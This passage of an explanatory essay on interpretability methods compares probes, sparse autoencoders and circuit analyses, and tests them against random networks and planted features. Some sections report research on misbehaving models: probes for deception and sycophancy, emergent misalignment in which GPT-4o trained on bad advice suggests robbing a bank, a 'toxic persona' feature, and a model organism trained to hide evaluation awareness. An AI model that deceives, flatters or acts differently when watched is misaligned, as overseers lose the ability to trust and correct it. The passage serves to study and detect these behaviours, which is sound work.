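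Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour as a poor substitute for looking inside a system. Careful studies of where a system fails can reveal which method it uses, much as a child's subtraction mistakes can reveal a faulty rule.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use an example from neuroscience to warn about interventions. If experimenters briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts the song by disturbing other circuits further along. So an intervention can show that a component makes a difference without showing what it does. For example, patching an attention head may change the model's answer even if that head isn't the one that works out whether the statement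 is true.

Joshi and colleagues cite van Fraassen and suggest that a constructive empiricist can use an autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. The parallel with platelets is not exact, because nobody can perceive a platelet unaided, whereas anyone can print out a model's activations and, with enough patience, calculate them by hand. One can still doubt whether the network uses a particular direction as a unit. As with the dense bodies, researchers can leave that question open and still investigate whether a result is an artifact of their prompts.

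The most useful way to compare the methods is to distinguish a vehicle from its content. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" can mean either a pattern inside the network (the vehicle) or the thing in the world that the pattern represents (its content). Skaer's two microscopes showed the dense bodies in the same places, but finding the calcium in them took an X-ray instrument. Similarly, probes and patching can both locate a pattern over the full stop while its content remains uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers can't tell whether a neuron responds to "doctor" or to "man" until they try a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. The corresponding test for whether a pattern represents truth is a falsehood that most people believe but that the model has had enough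 evidence to reject.

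## What happens when these methods are checked against each other and against known networks?

Researchers have compared probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses on the same models, and tested them on networks whose contents they already knew. Whether the methods agree depends a good deal on what counts as a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things to compare between two autoencoder entries: their directions, the texts that activate them, their effects on the model's output, and the descriptions people give them. Two entries can match in one respect and differ in another.

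### Three directions for "I don't know"

When a small language model doesn't know an answer, it may make one up or decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, nearly always with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei then looked for the direction in its activations that separates declining from making something up:

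- With a probe, a logistic regression on the activations just before the reply begins.
- With a sparse autoencoder of 32,768 entries, from which Kazei took an entry closely associated with refusals.
- By direct optimisation, in which a computer searched for the direction that most raises the probability of a refusal opening.

The three directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Kazei then took thirty questions that the model had answered incorrectly and pushed the activations along each direction. With a strong enough push, nearly every reply began like a refusal and about a third were real refusals, whichever direction Kazei used. Random directions did not have this effect at moderate strengths.

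Kazei's three directions looked like different things by their angles but like one thing by their effects. However, the directions overlap more than the angles suggest. The probe direction Kazei pushed along had a cosine of 0.25 with the autoencoder's, so a push of length 1,500 along it also moves the activations 375 along the autoencoder's direction. A push along the autoencoder's direction alone started to work at a length between 200 and 750. The shared part may therefore account for much of the effect, and Kazei concludes that the probe's direction works through this autoencoder entry.

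The match in effect is weaker evidence than it seems. The optimised direction was almost certain to produce refusal openings, because the computer had searched for a direction that did so. The effect is also almost entirely in the first word, so it has about as much detail as a single dot in a platelet. When Kazei forced the reply to begin with a refusal opening and left the activations alone, about a third of the replies again became refusals.

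That last result is also a reason to describe the three directions as controlling how a reply begins, rather than as the model's knowledge of its own ignorance. When Kazei pushed hard on questions the model had answered correctly, about half of the replies opened like a refusal and then gave the right answer anyway.

### When the effects disagree

The effect of steering a model along a direction can be as ambiguous as the direction itself. Bajwa and Poesio built five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. The probes used either logistic regression or the difference of means, and they combined activations across tokens in several ways. Bajwa and Poesio then shifted the model's activations along some of the resulting directions and measured the effect with two tests. In one, the model classified transcripts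 by whether they showed the behaviour. In the other, the model wrote replies, and a second language model scored them from 1 to 10.

For sycophancy about arithmetic, a moderate push along the difference of means raised the sycophancy score of the written replies from about 1 to 9.4, but also made them much less coherent. The same push moved the model's judgement of transcripts in the opposite direction, by −0.92 on a scale where 1 is the normal difference between candid and sycophantic transcripts. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported that the direction produces sycophancy or that it works against it, depending on the test.

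The probes agreed with one another best on text that resembled their training data. Bajwa and Poesio scored each probe by how often it ranked a deceptive example above an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. When only the instructions showed that the assistant was lying, as in the training data, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. On role-playing scenarios, where the lie was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.71. All five probes had learned from the same pairs of examples, so their high scores on familiar text are not independent confirmations.

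### Closer matches

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports much closer agreement in direction. For 17 concepts, the cosine between the concept's direction and the best-matching entry of a published autoencoder was between 0.51 and 0.84, at the layers where the concept's signal peaked. Picking the best match from many entries is not enough to explain cosines this high, because among 32,768 random directions in a space of 2,048 equally used dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.09.

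However, models seldom use their dimensions equally. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Random directions drawn with the same uneven spread nearly all lie along the same line. Ignoring sign, one pair in twenty had a cosine of at least 0.995, compared with at least 0.26 in OLMo-3, whose activations are more even. A cosine of 0.84 would therefore be good evidence of a match in OLMo-3 but no evidence in the raw activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Rescaling each dimension by its own spread removes much of the problem, but researchers still need to compare their result with random directions drawn from the model they are studying.

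Comparing directions can also hide agreement. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared several autoencoder designs on the same activations. Their directions matched poorly, and so did their entries' responses to random text, because the designs had divided the same shape into different pieces. The designs matched well when the comparison used only activations that belonged to one concept.

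Perhaps the most convincing agreement involves evidence from outside the activations. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an autoencoder of 2.1 million entries. They picked the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most, pushed the model along each one's direction, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly. One of these, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Pushing the original model along its direction produced misalignment, and pushing the misaligned models the opposite way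 suppressed it.

Wang and colleagues selected entries by their effects, so it is no surprise that those entries had effects. But they had trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's original training text, before anyone trained the model on bad advice, so they could not have adjusted its dictionary to fit the result. They also found a similar pattern in the written reasoning of another model, o3-mini. After training that rewarded wrong answers, versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona", which a faulty autoencoder could not have caused. Because this evidence comes from a different model, it supports the general explanation better than it supports this particular entry.

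Researchers can also misinterpret what two methods agree on. Tiwari and colleagues picked out autoencoder entries that both closely matched a truth probe and strongly affected the model's output. When the model was instructed to deceive and judged statements with a single word, removing these entries changed its answer from "True" to "False". This made its answer wrong for true statements and correct for a false one. The two standards had agreed on entries that do affect the output, but those entries controlled a leaning towards one answer regardless of the facts, so it would have been a mistake to interpret them as the model's grasp of truth.

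### Circuits that look different

Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 circuits to find out whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. In their task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should predict D. They used five Pythia models and drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each combination of model and word set, and kept the algorithm and its settings fixed for each model.

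In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another extraction's test data as on their own (a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02). Connections that appeared in only one band also helped with the other bands 81–97% as much as with their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits.

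Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an older model, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale varied choices that competent analysts could defend, rather than only the words. These included how to score connections, what to replace a deleted connection with, and how to measure success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their combined connections.

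Mahale's circuits did not seem to be interchangeable either. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. But two circuits with similar success rates will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's figure of 0.0146 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on 59.7% of examples. The circuits had similar success rates, but knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

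| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | The words in the inputs | The analyst's settings, the prompts and the sample |
| Average accuracy of circuits | 88–96% (four larger models) | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Both right or both wrong | 78–93% (four larger models) | 60% |
| Corrected for chance | Not reported | 0.015 |

The findings conflict partly because the two studies varied different things. Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, that gave the part of the network responsible and the size of the circuit. Two analysts with randomly chosen settings would produce different statements 73% of the time. This fell to 59% if they used the same measure of success, but stayed at 73% if they shared only the random sample of prompts. So Mahale also found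 that changing the inputs makes little difference, and most of the disagreement came from choices that Makou and colleagues had held fixed.

Circuits that barely work explain another part of the low agreement. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a third had only 10. The smallest were right about half the time, and one would not expect two such circuits to fail on the same examples. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right about 95% of the time.

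The correction for chance accounts for much of the rest. If two circuits are each right with probability *a*, and their failures are unrelated, they will agree on a share of examples equal to

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For accuracies of 88% and 96%, this gives 79% and 92%. Makou and colleagues found agreement of 78–93%, so by this rough calculation their circuits may not have agreed much more often than chance would predict either. They showed that their circuits succeed about equally often and that none is specialised for its own band of words, but not that the circuits treat each example in the same way. But kappa can understate how similar two circuits are when they seldom fail, because a few borderline examples could easily go differently in circuits that work alike.

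Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks on a task with two rules, one for copying and one for recalling memorised pairs. In six of these networks, removing components showed that the rules depended on different parts. Using their method, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function. This makes it less likely that they missed large differences between common and rare words.

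They also found a fault in how researchers usually test circuits. Many studies keep every output of a selected component, including connections that the algorithm rejected. In the largest model, this raised the apparent accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Two laboratories that tested circuits this way could easily agree that a very incomplete circuit explained the behaviour.

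Mahale's result is more troubling for someone who has to rely on a circuit. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the model's behaviour came mainly from its early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, was that it came mainly from its late layers. Mahale's circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the method does find something. But an analyst who tried only one defensible set of choices would have no reason to suspect that another set supports a conflicting statement.

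### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some were bound to appear responsive by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with an untrained language model, whose weights are random. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could tell the positive ones from the negative ones better than chance. The paper cites similar results for sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses.

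In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders this way on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the entries, and scored each description by how well it predicted which words activate the entry. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, while random networks did somewhat worse in the smaller ones.

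As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice. The scores then fell nearly to chance. This suggests that random networks had scored well because they still give each word a consistent pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can find an entry for that word. The entry reflects a real pattern in the activations and is not an artifact of the autoencoder, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a concept.

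Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the networks. In deeper layers of the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random ones, they still responded to only one or a few words. The usual scores did not reflect this difference because an entry that responds only to the word "wonderful" is easy to describe.

Several methods could agree about such an entry. If most of the positive reviews contained "wonderful", a probe for positive feeling would probably rely on the word's direction, and an autoencoder might have an entry pointing the same way. The two directions would then match even in a random network, which has learned nothing. Agreement in a trained network is therefore evidence that the network has learned the concept only if the methods would be less likely to agree in a random one.

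Microscopists usually have to guess *c*, the probability that a shared error makes two methods agree, but researchers can measure it with random networks. Suppose a probe and an autoencoder match on 80 of 100 concepts in a trained network. If they match on 5 of the same 100 concepts in random copies of the network, the likelihood ratio is 16, as it was for the ten dots. If they match on 60, the ratio is only about 1.3, so someone who began with even odds should end at about 57%.

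Such a test can take little compute. *Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on a number of randomised networks and seeing where the real one ranks. If there were no real difference, the chance of the real network beating all of 20 random copies would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Resetting a single block of the network instead tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would have found something in any labelling.

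But a random network cannot reveal every shared error. If a model had learned which statements are expected, but not which are true, a probe and an autoencoder could both lead researchers to mistake expectedness for truth. A copy with random weights would represent neither, so the methods would not agree there, and the control would wrongly suggest that their agreement on the trained model was reliable. Measuring *c* on random networks therefore captures only the part that doesn't depend on learning. To measure the rest, researchers need trained networks and must know what those networks have learned.

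### Planted features

Hacking trusted the lettered grid because people had made it. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a test with planted features. Researchers generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen, train an autoencoder on those activations, and check whether it recovers the directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in activations of 100 numbers each, with about 20 directions active at a time. They configured four autoencoder designs with the right total number of directions and the right number active at once. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which always keeps a fixed number of entries,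 recovered 99.9%.

They then made some directions much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The designs would have looked equally good if compared only by how well they rebuilt the activations. Researchers don't know the right answer for a real model, and that score is one of the main measures they have.

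Planted features differ from real ones, just as metal letters differ from platelets. Korznikov and colleagues chose their directions independently, whereas real concepts are related to one another. Their test was also unusually crowded, with 20 directions active at once in a space of only 100 numbers. In the real model they studied next, Gemma-2-2B, their autoencoders typically used about 160 entries to describe 2,304 numbers. The low recovery rates may therefore make these designs look worse than they are in practice. But the test does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

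For Gemma-2-2B itself, the researchers had no known answer to check against, so they built autoencoders that were kept partly random. Some had fixed random directions, some had fixed random rules for when each entry becomes active, and some had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
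| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that the usual tests barely distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They are weaker evidence that trained dictionaries contain nothing real, because one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature orthogonal to its starting point. Kazei's directions had much the same effect with far less overlap than that. An autoencoder trained under this constraint may therefore score well because it has learned a good deal.

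In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the text instead of the activations. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes identified the concepts considerably better than autoencoders did, except when two concepts almost always occurred together. Most autoencoder entries responded to only one concept, but each concept was typically spread over about ten entries.

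By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the entries therefore distinguished well between concepts. But when Mueller and colleagues pushed the model along the best entry for one concept, they often changed other concepts too. For example, turning up an entry that responds only to sentiment may also affect tense.

### When the methods find nothing

Training a network to carry a known label is a more realistic version of planting. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a large language model to reveal a certain judgement through a marker in its replies, so they knew what each method should find in the activations. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods, and none recovered the label reliably.

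If the label had been unknown, so many failures would have looked like strong evidence that the model had made no such judgement. But Donnelly and colleagues had built all the methods on the original model and then applied them to the retrained one. If retraining had changed how the model represents the judgement, all of them could have failed for the same reason. Methods can share a source of error whether they miss something real or find something that isn't there.

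A positive control can show whether a method is able to find anything at a given place. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether OLMo-3's directions for refusing a request lie among its directions for moral content, and measured the share of a direction's length that lies within a small set of moral directions. The positive control was to measure moral directions outside the set, which should score high. At the last token before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but one random direction in twenty scored 0.557 or more, so the measurement could not distinguish moral directions from random ones there.

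The reason was that the activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, although each consists of thousands of numbers. A random direction in a space of *D* equally used dimensions has a typical share of

√(*k* / *D*)

within any set of *k* perpendicular directions. With *k* = 3 and *D* = 14.7, this is about 0.45, the same as the moral directions scored. If the activations had used 4,000 dimensions equally, it would have been less than 0.03, and 0.45 would have been an impressive result.

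So a low score for refusal at that token would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral content. Repeating the measurement on other models might not have exposed the problem, because Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly narrow range of activations at the corresponding token in all four models examined. At the tokens of the request itself, where OLMo-3's activations spread over 40 or more effective dimensions, the moral directions did stand out from random ones.
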